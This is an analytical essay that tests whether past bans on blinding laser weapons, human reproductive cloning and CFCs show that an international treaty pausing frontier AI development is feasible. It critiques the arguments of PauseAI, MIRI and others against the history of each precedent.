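# Treaty precedents for an AI pause: blinding lasers, human cloning and CFCs

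## The argument and its premises

An AI pause would be an agreement between states to stop building general AI systems more powerful than today's until developers can make them safe. Advocates of a pause often face the objection that nobody can stop a technology once it comes within reach, and they tend to answer with historical precedents. In 1995 governments adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. Dozens of countries have outlawed reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby that is a genetic copy of another person. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Advocates argue that if states could do all this, they can also halt work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

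PauseAI, a network of volunteers and local groups around a non-profit organisation, makes the argument in its plainest form. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. According to its *FAQ*, its proposed ban would cover only general systems more powerful than the present ones. Almost all existing AI would stay legal, as would most future models. The ban would last until developers know how to build provably safe AI and have it under democratic control. In a 2026 post, PauseAI described its public demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, "ultimately anchored in a binding international treaty".

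### PauseAI's case from precedent

PauseAI wants a treaty because it sees companies and governments in a race. Companies earn far more from the best model than from the second best, and governments expect strategic and economic power from leading, so neither has much reason to stop alone. Its *Theory of Change* moves from this problem to a treaty in one sentence, which says that treaties banned blinding lasers and CFCs, "so we can also ban superhuman AI through a treaty". It adds that a small group of countries usually starts such a treaty, often at a summit, and others join later. PauseAI also describes a route that needs no treaty. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that train large models, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines TSMC depends on, so a halt at any one of the three would stop the industry.

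PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* has a longer list of eight precedents: the Montreal Protocol, the conventions on biological weapons, chemical weapons and hostile weather modification, the Outer Space Treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the 2005 United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning. It does not include blinding lasers. The cloning declaration only called on states to act, yet PauseAI counts 60 countries with full or partial bans and no verified case of a cloned human. It suggests that many separate national laws might be enough for other dangerous technologies too.

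That suggestion fits poorly with the insistence on a treaty, and the same page even claims that a ban in the United States, or in California alone, would pause cutting-edge development because the rest of the world is far behind. Others who favour a halt disagree. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone. If their estimate is even roughly right, only an international pause is worth defending, and that is the version for which the precedents matter.

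### Four steps and two conclusions

PauseAI does not set out its premises. Written in full, the argument has four steps:

1. States restrained blinding lasers, reproductive cloning and CFCs.
2. The restraint worked, and the agreements were a cause of its working.
3. Frontier AI is similar to these technologies in the respects that matter.
4. So states can achieve an AI pause.

The second step claims both that the technologies were restrained and that the bans were the reason. Nobody has cloned a human being, but that alone doesn't show that the bans prevented it. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on how societies steer dangerous inventions, thinks the restriction on cloning succeeded "simply because the demand for the technology is very low". If Sandberg is right, the laws did little to prevent cloning, and the case is weak evidence about a technology that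 many people want. "The respects that matter" in the third step are whatever made the earlier restraints hold, so nobody can judge whether AI is similar without first finding out why each of them held.

The word "can" in the conclusion has two meanings. The weaker one, the possibility claim, is that some dangerous technologies have been halted internationally, so halting one is not impossible. The stronger one, the feasibility claim, is that states could agree on a pause on frontier AI and the pause would hold. The possibility claim requires only the first two steps of the argument, and only for a single case. The Montreal Protocol shows that states can give up a harmful technology even if AI does not resemble CFCs at all. The feasibility claim also requires AI to be similar to the technologies that were halted. PauseAI moves between the two claims. Its feasibility page opens by saying that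 a pause "is not impossible", but a plan for people to spend years lobbying for a treaty has to rest on something stronger.

One success is enough to establish the possibility claim, because the opposing thesis, "technology cannot be stopped", means that every attempt fails. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which Sandberg discusses, is a more careful form of that thesis. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Because the conjecture covers the whole future, a ban from 1995 is no evidence against it, since somebody may still build the weapon in 2095. But an advocate of a pause can accept the conjecture, because a pause is a delay. The advocate only has to reject the short-run claim that states cannot hold a technology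 back even for some years, and the precedents are evidence against that claim.

The precedents count for less against a sceptic who accepts that states have stopped other technologies but thinks AI in particular is too profitable or too easy to hide. More examples of successful treaties will not settle that disagreement, because it is about whether AI is similar enough to those technologies.

### What a list of successes leaves out

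A list of successes is also not enough to estimate the odds that the next attempt will succeed, because that requires a count of all attempts, including failures. Suppose all eight entries on PauseAI's list were clear successes. The same list would fit a success rate of 80 per cent if states had tried to restrain a technology ten times, or 4 per cent if they had tried two hundred times.

Failed bans are easy to find. Sandberg recalls that Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely to please its dairy industry, and that the United States tried in the 1990s to stop strong encryption from spreading, but portable computer code defeated the export controls. Recreational drugs are still widely produced and used despite decades of global effort against them. These cases vary in how closely they resemble an AI treaty, and margarine never threatened anyone's survival, so they should not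 simply be counted in a success rate for such treaties. Comparing them with the bans that held, Sandberg concludes that bans can work where the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where one authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail where people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, where incentives are strong and where many parties have a stake. Someone who looked only at the successes would miss this contrast and might credit the treaties with results that were due to low demand.

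Selecting successes is legitimate for some purposes. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* deliberately collects cases in which someone could have expected to profit from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. Its purpose is to learn under what circumstances such concerns can overcome large incentives. A collection of this kind is better suited to that question than to showing how often restraint succeeds.

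The record is also biased in the opposite direction, and sceptics give this too little attention. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar writing in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), points out that people remember dangerous weapons and failed arms control but tend to forget technologies that nobody built. States undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb that was never built. Maas argues that later observers too readily assume such projects were never workable. There may therefore be more cases of restraint than any list suggests. Yet many of Maas's cases ended because of cost, bureaucratic infighting or changed priorities, and only a few because of concern about risk or respect for a treaty. They are thus stronger evidence that technological advance is not inevitable than that treaties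 stop it. Maas is cautious about AI, which he thinks lacks many of the features that made coordinated bans possible.

### Other versions of the argument

The physicist Anthony Aguirre made an early appeal to precedent in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), an essay he first posted in November 2023. He lists technologies that humanity chose not to develop or to stop advancing: human cloning, human germ-line engineering (heritable changes to a person's genes), eugenics and advanced bioweapons. He uses the list to answer people who take the advance of AI as a given, and little in the essay depends on it. The germ-line example is imperfect, since Sandberg cites the Chinese scientist He Jiankui as having carried out germ-line editing without state oversight.

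Aguirre's argument has six steps, none of which requires frontier AI to resemble cloning. He argues that AI that rivals or exceeds human experts may be only years away; that it carries risks up to human extinction; that weaker systems can deliver nearly all the benefits people want; that the remaining benefits can wait; that the weaker systems' own risks are manageable; and that a halt is feasible. The last step relies on hardware. Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computation used to train a model and on the speed at which it runs, with the chips themselves reporting their use. His reference point for training was about 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, the estimated amount used to train GPT-4, then among the most capable models.

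At about the same time, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) cited the Montreal Protocol in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* to support a single international body for advanced AI. They wrote that their historical examples show countries coming together in the face of "comparable global health or security risks". Calling the risks "comparable" asserts the similarity that the argument has to prove.

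The best-known recent version of the argument, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asks for less than a pause. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, such as controlling the launch of nuclear weapons or copying itself without human authorisation. Its organisers presented it at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories. As evidence that such limits are possible, they cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol, the cloning declaration and the High Seas Treaty. A narrow prohibition on one use of AI is closer to the laser protocol than a general halt would be, so the comparison is easier to defend. But the organisers overreach when they state that humanity "has consistently come together" when inaction would be catastrophic, because a handful of treaties cannot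 show how often this happens.

The Biological Weapons Convention is also a doubtful success. When the call appeared on the online forum LessWrong, a reader objected to this example, citing the convention's weak verification and the Soviet Union's violations. The organisers replied that they knew of the difficulty and had asked for enforcement and verification for that reason. Their reply is fair, but in it they concede that a signed treaty may not have worked. PauseAI's list includes the same convention.

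Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would mean human extinction. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the book's website, they draw on a much wider range of examples, including uranium enrichment, new drugs, housing and even hairdressing, all of which American authorities regulate, often more heavily than Yudkowsky and Soares would like. These examples are good evidence that governments can slow an industry down, but weaker evidence that rival states can restrain one another. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, think the obstacle is people's failure to understand the threat.

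Aaron Scher, one of the MIRI researchers behind the 2025 draft agreement, states the limits of the analogies most clearly. In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) goes through nuclear arms control, the biological and chemical weapons conventions and the Montreal Protocol, and says such things "have been done before to some extent". He says these precedents should dispel the idea that governing AI is a non-starter, but do not show that it will be easy.

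Scher then lists the differences. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI. More powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous, and the world does not yet see it as a threat in the way it sees nerve gas. Scher puts the CFC market at the time of the Montreal Protocol at about $10 billion and Nvidia's stock at $4 trillion, but the ratio means little because one figure is the size of a market and the other is the value of a company. Scher's own loose guess is that the AI industry is something like thirty times larger. One difference favours a pause, but only if governments believe it. A nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would kill them along with everyone else.

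In the written agreement, Scher and colleagues also say that precedent shows "that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective", and their reasons for expecting it to be effective are mostly specific to AI. They cite the laser protocol as a precedent for preventing a new weapon, but observe that its wording does not try to keep everyone everywhere from testing such a device or making one by accident. They think an agreement on superintelligence would have to do so. The Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb. On MIRI's view of the danger, an AI agreement would have failed at the first such exception. A restraint can therefore count as a success by the standards of its own field and still fall short of what these advocates need. Barnett and Scher (2025) had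 already conceded in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a global halt has "no perfect historical analogies".

### PauseAI's replies to "AI is different"

PauseAI anticipates the objection that AI is unlike the technologies states have restrained, and gives two replies. The first is that "everything that ever happened had a first time". Every kind of treaty was once without precedent, and its negotiators had to deal with the peculiarities of their subject. This is true, and it refutes the view that a treaty without precedent is impossible. But it supports only the claim that a treaty is possible. It also weakens PauseAI's appeal to precedent, because if an unprecedented treaty can succeed, the precedents were never essential and the case for a pause has to rest on the particulars of AI.

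The second reply argues that some of those particulars make AI easier to regulate. PauseAI says that a pause would not take away products people already use, and that it would not face opposition from many companies able to lobby or from workers about to lose their jobs. Polls show majority support for a pause, with no partisan divide. Where economic incentives do work against a pause, PauseAI notes that they also worked against abolishing slavery.

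The point about products is sound, because current models would stay legal under the proposal. The point about lobbying is hard to reconcile with PauseAI's own explanation of why there is no pause yet, which begins with how strongly companies and countries want to be first. A few very rich companies can lobby as well as many small ones. PauseAI's argument about the supply chain is stronger. It names a single dominant firm at each of three stages. Scher thinks that about three factories in the world make the central component of the most advanced AI chips, but calls the figure speculative.

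## Bans adopted before use: blinding lasers and human cloning

Governments adopted the laser protocol and the laws against human cloning before either technology was in use. In this respect, these bans resemble an AI pause, which would forbid systems that nobody has built yet, more closely than the phase-out of CFCs does. The laser protocol is a binding treaty. The attempt at a worldwide treaty on cloning failed, and the restrictions are mostly in national law.

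### How the laser ban came about

At the International Conference of the Red Cross in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution declaring it illegal to use lasers against people. Doswald-Beck (1996) recounts in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few states with an interest in such weapons opposed it, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. Sweden then raised the issue at the United Nations General Assembly and met the same indifference.

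Between 1989 and 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, held four meetings about blinding lasers with experts on lasers, eye medicine, psychiatry and law. At one meeting, the experts compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of regulation argued that it was better to be blind than dead. At the last meeting, most participants favoured adding a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty designed to let states add rules on new weapons later.

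The chance to ban blinding lasers came only because governments called a review conference of the CCW to tighten its rules on landmines. Sweden had to press hard to keep a new protocol on lasers possible. By January 1995, twenty-five countries supported one. The United States was the only country to oppose any protocol on the subject, but the conference was likely to decide by consensus, so one determined objector could have blocked it.

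In 1988, American military lawyers concluded that soldiers could lawfully use lasers to blind. They reasoned in *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), since republished by the ICRC, that bullets and shell fragments also blind people and kill far more of them, so a laser wound was more humane. They also thought a ban would be inconsistent, because it would allow a rangefinder aimed at a tank to blind the soldiers riding on it but forbid aiming the same beam at a man walking ten metres away.

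The US government dropped this position within five weeks. On 31 August 1995 the US military awarded a $16.8 million contract for fifty rifle-mounted lasers and twenty-five training units, the start of a $275 million programme for about 2,500 lasers. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers designed to blind permanently and would support negotiations against them. On 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were settling the text, the Pentagon cancelled the programme. This chronology comes from *Blinding Laser Weapons* by Peters (1996), who attended the talks for Human Rights Watch.

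Pressure had been growing all year. In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to Perry. That spring the Chinese arms maker Norinco had offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising its ability to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. Doswald-Beck thinks such developments helped the campaign, because they changed the minds of ministries that had considered the weapon a remote prospect. Perry also met little resistance at home. Peters reports that few senior officers thought blinding useful or appropriate, and quotes a Pentagon official who saw "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

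The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. It entered into force in July 1998, and 109 states had joined by April 2018. The United States joined in 2009, more than thirteen years after it gave up its laser programme.

### What the protocol forbids and what it allows

Article 1 bars states from using laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their functions, and from transferring them to anyone. The rule protects the naked eye and the eye behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses. Article 2 requires states to take precautions, such as training, to avoid blinding people with other lasers. Article 3 exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment.

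The text is this narrow because armies already depended on lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and many of those devices work at wavelengths that damage the retina. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges. The protocol also does not ban lasers built to kill, an oddity that Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* criticizes.

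Article 3 leaves some doubt about whether lasers may be aimed at binoculars. The lenses concentrate the beam, which burns the user's eye. Doswald-Beck argues that such blindness cannot be called incidental, since it is the direct result of firing. Peters reads the article the same way but still considers the clause a significant exemption, inserted in the last week of talks.

Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four objected that this would require verification, meaning a way to check whether parties were complying, and that there was no time to negotiate it. The chairman also believed that a production ban would need intrusive checks. Austria had proposed a much milder compliance article, under which parties would consult one another about problems, but even that lapsed for lack of time. The protocol therefore has no inspections and no ban on research, development or production.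 Perry confirmed this reading in May 1996, though he added that the Pentagon did not intend to pay for weapons it could not use.

These omissions matter for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, in which Scher and colleagues cite the protocol as a precedent for preventing a technology's development. The protocol allows a party to design, test, manufacture and store blinding lasers, so legally it is not such a precedent. The gap is wider than the one they concede, since the protocol would not stop even deliberate mass production.

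The protocol is better evidence that a ban on use can discourage development indirectly. As Perry's remark suggests, a weapon that an army may neither fire nor sell is a poor investment. But this works only where the danger comes from use. Some advocates of an AI pause fear that a system could escape control while its makers are still building or testing it. They need a ban on building, which the laser negotiators left out because they could not agree on how to verify it.

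### Whether the weapons were ever made

Human Rights Watch's 2015 memorandum *Precedent for Preemption* states that blinding lasers "have never been produced or used in armed conflict", even by states outside the protocol. The claim about production is wrong if small batches count. Norinco's ZM-87 was a 77-pound, tripod-mounted laser advertised as able to damage eyes permanently at two to three miles. According to The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns*, the company made twenty-two and apparently sold several abroad. Production reportedly ended in 2000, two years after the protocol took effect.

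Human Rights Watch's earlier report, *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), said more cautiously that no country was believed to have begun full-scale production or to have fielded the weapons in significant numbers. The United States already had prototypes of at least five systems, and its army had sent two of them, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War without using them.

It is harder to establish whether anyone has used a blinding laser. Investigators suspected a ZM-87 in 1997, when a Canadian pilot and an American naval officer suffered eye injuries while photographing a Russian merchant ship off Washington State, and again in 2003, when a laser lit up two American helicopters near the Korean border. Nobody confirmed either case, and neither took place in an armed conflict. The 1995 report quotes American military intelligence as finding it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the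 Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. If so, the weapon had already seen some use when states banned it, although nobody had deployed it widely.

Later Chinese weapons are a greater worry. In December 2015 China's military newspaper described "home-made blinding laser weapons" whose main purpose was to blind targets at short distance or damage night-vision equipment. A laser-safety website reproduced the passage under the title *China: Military is equipped with blinding laser weapons*. The description sounds like an admission of a breach, but the maker of one of the guns pictured, the PY132A, advertises blindness lasting ten to sixty seconds, which the protocol permits. Without inspections, outsiders have to rely on the maker's description.

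Dazzlers, lasers meant to blind temporarily, raise the same difficulty. Human Rights Watch's *HRW questions US laser programs blinding laser weapon ban becomes international law* (1998) warned that dazzlers might be blinding weapons "in disguise". American and British troops later used them in Iraq and Afghanistan. VICE reports that in 2009 friendly fire from lasers blinded one American soldier in one eye and forced three others to leave Iraq for treatment. Whether a laser blinds temporarily or permanently depends partly on distance, so a lawful weapon can cause the blindness the treaty was meant to prevent.

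On this record, the ban on blinding lasers has held in the most important respect, since no army is known to blind its enemies systematically, although the technology still exists.

### Why the laser ban held

Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, offers the fullest explanation. Combining an analysis of past weapons bans with a similar study by Sean Watts, Crootof lists twelve conditions that favour success:

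- The weapon is ineffective, or other means can achieve the same military end.
- It is familiar enough for states to understand its effects, and they have regulated it or something similar before.
- It is unlikely to disrupt armies or societies, and no armed force has yet integrated it.
- It causes needless suffering, or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.
- It is notorious enough to rouse campaigners, and states are committed to regulation.
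- The ban is clear and narrow, and others can identify violations.

Blinding lasers met most of these conditions. States knew what they were giving up, and they gave up little because they kept every other military laser and could often use a dazzler for the same job. Human Rights Watch had reached a similar view in 1995, after interviewing people inside the American programmes. The lasers needed a clear line of sight and added little to an army that already had long-range guided weapons. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on them without fully fielding any system.

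The laser ban fits the last condition badly, since outsiders often cannot tell a dazzler from a blinding weapon. The ban has survived without reliable detection, probably because no state had much to gain from cheating. A handful of treaties is too few to show how much each of the twelve conditions contributes, but the laser case suggests that a ban can last despite weak checks if there is little demand for what it prohibits.

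Concern that blinding lasers would spread was another motive for the ban. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting predicted that rich countries would have these weapons to themselves for twenty or thirty years at most. A mass-produced blinding laser would cost about as much as a rifle, and the armies that relied most on binoculars and gunsights had the most to lose once everyone had one. According to Human Rights Watch, this reasoning helped persuade militaries that they were better off if nobody had the weapon.

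Most likely, the lasers' low military value made them easy to give up and public pressure got governments to do so. The United States had just ordered its first fifty when it changed course. The weapon was officially meant for use against optical equipment, and army lawyers had advised in 1994 that a ban on weapons intended solely to blind would not affect it. Human Rights Watch even suspected that Perry's statement had been worded to protect the programme. The Pentagon cancelled the weapon anyway, which suggests that stigma affected even weapons that the legal text did not cover.

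Crootof and Human Rights Watch were arguing about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. CCW members were still discussing these weapons in 2026. Human Rights Watch accepts that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare", while autonomous weapons could transform it. It concludes that this difference strengthens the case for a ban, because a revolutionary weapon could start an arms race, upset the balance of power and harm far more people. Crootof objects that the memorandum does not address how the same difference affects states' willingness to give the weapon up.

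Both points can be true. Human Rights Watch has shown why a ban on a revolutionary weapon would be more valuable, and Crootof has shown why it would be harder to get. An advocate who cites the laser protocol to show that an AI pause is feasible needs to address Crootof's objection. The size of the danger answers that objection only if governments come to fear the technology more than they want it.

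### Cloning: a failed treaty and many national laws

In 2001, four years after Scottish scientists presented Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, France and Germany proposed a United Nations convention against reproductive cloning. Hardly any government defended it. The talks broke down because governments could not agree on whether to ban research cloning too, in which scientists create a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells and never place it in a womb. The United States, Costa Rica and many Catholic countries wanted to ban both, arguing that research cloning creates human life in order to destroy it. Britain, Belgium, China and others wanted to ban only the birth of clones and let each state decide on research cloning.

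In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter. A year later the negotiators gave up on a convention. The General Assembly instead adopted the non-binding United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Each government can decide for itself which forms meet that description. Britain voted against the declaration and continued to license cloning research.

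The declaration, which PauseAI and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite as a precedent, is closer to a failure. Almost every state agreed on the narrow ban, but they could not adopt it because one camp refused to accept it without a wider ban. Negotiators of an AI treaty could repeat the mistake if they tied a halt on the most powerful systems to disputes about present-day AI.

Europe does have a binding treaty. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that prohibits any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It came into force in 2001, and about two dozen states have ratified it. Britain and Germany have not, though both outlaw reproductive cloning at home. The protocol leaves the term "human being" to national law, and the Netherlands declared that it understood the term to mean only a person who has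 been born. That ambiguity kept disagreement over research cloning from blocking the protocol, as it later blocked agreement at the talks in New York.

Elsewhere, countries adopted bans one by one. Britain passed its law in a few weeks in 2001, after a court ruled that existing legislation did not cover cloned embryos. The United States has never passed a federal statute. The House of Representatives voted for a ban on all human cloning in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate, like the United Nations, divided over whether to ban cloning for research. Some American states have their own bans, and since 1998 the Food and Drug Administration has maintained that nobody may try to clone a person without its permission.

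### Why there are no human clones

PauseAI infers from the absence of any verified clone that separate national laws may be enough to contain a dangerous technology. Biology offers a rival explanation. In *Cloning of Macaque Monkeys by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (2018), Liu and colleagues in Shanghai reported the first primates cloned by the method that produced Dolly:

| Source of the cells | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Pregnancies | Live births | Lasting survivors |
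|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal tissue | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Adult monkeys | 181 | 42 | 22 | 2 | 0 |

At the better of these rates, producing one healthy child would take about ten surrogate mothers and forty embryos. Copying an adult would require adult cells, and both infant monkeys cloned from adult cells died soon after birth. The following year the same institute cloned five macaques from a young monkey already born, but this took 325 embryos and 65 surrogates. So during the two decades when countries were passing their bans, nobody had a method that a responsible doctor could have offered to a patient.

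The danger to the child would have deterred most doctors even without a law. Demand was also weak, as Sandberg argues, because infertile couples have other ways to have children and few people want a genetic copy of themselves. Some demand did exist, though, and the fertility doctor Panayiotis Zavos said in 2009 that he had placed eleven cloned embryos in four women, none of whom had a lasting pregnancy. If he was telling the truth, he was stopped by the failure rate rather than the law.

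The laws probably helped prevent human cloning. They kept universities, public funders and established clinics out of the field, and a technique improves slowly when only mavericks practise it. But this is a guess about what would have happened without the laws, and there is slight evidence against it: the United States has no national ban, and no clone has appeared there either. The bans have not yet been tested against a cheap, reliable technique that many people wanted.

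After gene editing became easier, a scientist in China broke a ban on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines had prohibited such pregnancies since 2003, but they carried no criminal penalty of their own. The authorities did not stop him from recruiting couples and carrying out the work, which became public after the twins were born. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. A 2021 amendment to China's criminal code made it an offence to implant edited or cloned human embryos.

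The case counts against PauseAI's inference, since national rules like those it credits in cloning failed once a small team could do the work. Defenders of those rules can reply that the damage was limited to three children and that the state then strengthened its law. That reply is reasonable for gene editing, where a violation harms a few people and leaves time to respond, but it offers little reassurance to people who believe that a single violation of an AI pause could be fatal.

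### Whether a moratorium ends

In *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) argues that moratoria like those on cloning tend to become permanent. California, for example, imposed a five-year moratorium on cloning human beings in 1997 and made the ban permanent in 2002. Such bans are hard to lift partly because safety was the least disputed reason for prohibiting cloning, and nobody can show that cloning a person is safe without attempting it. A pause that lasts until AI is provably safe could run into the same problem, although research on weaker systems would remain legal.

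In 1974 biologists adopted a moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, but they resumed them within about two years under new safety rules. They wanted to continue the work and had the standing to argue for it, whereas hardly anyone lobbied for human cloning. AI companies would lobby hard to end a pause, so California's experience probably overstates the risk that a pause would become permanent.

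## Ending an existing industry: the Montreal Protocol and CFCs

By the mid-1980s chemical companies were making about a million tonnes of CFCs a year. Refrigerators and air conditioners ran on them, electronics factories cleaned circuit boards with them, and manufacturers used them to blow insulating foam and as propellants in spray cans. Almost nobody lost a livelihood when states banned blinding lasers and human cloning, but under the Montreal Protocol states shut down a profitable trade on which households and whole industries relied. Of the three precedents, the protocol is the best evidence that states can give up a profitable technology.

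### From a hypothesis to a phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs were dangerous because of the stability that made them useful. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks the gases down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

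The United States accounted for almost half of world CFC use in the mid-1970s, according to Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Many American shoppers stopped buying CFC sprays, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most aerosols. After that, the pressure to act eased. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, while the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16 per cent in 1979 to 2–4 per cent in 1984. The Vienna Convention, which governments signed in March 1985, provided for joint research but put no limit on CFCs.

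Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had dropped by roughly a third. No model had predicted such a hole. Its cause was still uncertain when delegates met in Montreal in September 1987, and they settled on halving CFC use. Research flights through the hole that same month tied the loss to chlorine, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was thinning over the populated northern latitudes too. Governments then tightened the limits on the main CFCs twice:

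| Meeting | Wealthier countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level from 1989; 20 per cent cut from 1993; 50 per cent cut from 1998 | Same steps, ten years later |
| London, 1990 | Full phase-out by 2000 | Full phase-out by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Full phase-out by 1996 | No change |

States accepted a moderate cut in CFCs while the science was still in dispute, but they agreed to end them only after measurements had shown the damage to the ozone layer.

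### How the treaty works

Each party limits both its production and its consumption of the controlled substances. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a government can calculate it from the records of a few chemical plants and its customs service, without counting the refrigerators in use. The treaty also weights each substance by how much ozone it destroys, so in the early years a country could choose which uses to cut first.

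Countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per head received the ten-year delay. China and India still stayed out, since they had done little to cause the problem and wanted cheap refrigeration. In London in 1990, the wealthier parties therefore created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching factories to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

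The fund still operates. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty. That is well below the $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion an expert panel had estimated, a range reported in allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test* (2026).

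Trade rules put pressure on countries outside the treaty. From 1990, parties could not import CFCs from non-parties, and restrictions on exports and on products such as refrigerators followed. A country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers, and the loss grew as more countries joined. The rules also prevented what economists call leakage, in which factories move to places where the limits do not apply. The economist Scott Barrett gives these rules much of the credit in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Sunstein's account overlaps heavily with Barrett's but puts less weight on them.

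The treaty's most unusual feature is that its members can tighten the schedule for a substance already on the list without each state having to ratify the change. They do this through an "adjustment", which binds every party. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. If the parties can't reach consensus on an adjustment, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, provided that includes a majority of both the richer and the poorer countries. The parties have always reached consensus on adjustments, but a lone objector knows that the others could outvote it, which was not the case at the laser talks.

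The parties have since added other ozone-destroying chemicals to the treaty, including HCFCs, which are less damaging to ozone than CFCs and which industry used as a temporary substitute. In 2016, in Kigali, they added HFCs, which do not deplete ozone but warm the climate. allAfrica reported in November 2026 that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali amendment.

### What the United States stood to gain

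Barrett and Sunstein both explain American support for the treaty with estimates that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in 1988. They cover the original treaty, which only halved CFC use, and count costs and benefits to the United States alone, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| Who cuts CFCs | US benefit | US cost | US net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
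| All parties to the treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

Most of the benefit would come from preventing skin cancer deaths among Americans over many decades. Complying would cost the United States the same whether or not other countries complied, and the benefit of acting alone would be about 65 times that cost.

If the United States had acted alone, it would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. The EPA projected that unrestrained use of CFCs would destroy about 16 per cent of ozone by 2050, and that American cuts alone would reduce the loss to about 10 per cent. By 2100 the loss would be close to 50 per cent either way. The delay would still have been worth far more than $21 billion, because it would have spared several generations of Americans some of the radiation.

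The United States also had little reason to rely on other countries' cuts alone. Those cuts seem to have been worth about $2,202 billion to Americans, which is the benefit of acting together minus the benefit of acting alone. If the benefits simply add up, the United States could have had that much for nothing by staying out, but joining gained it another $1,373 billion at a cost of $21 billion. Cutting CFCs was thus the better choice whatever other countries did.

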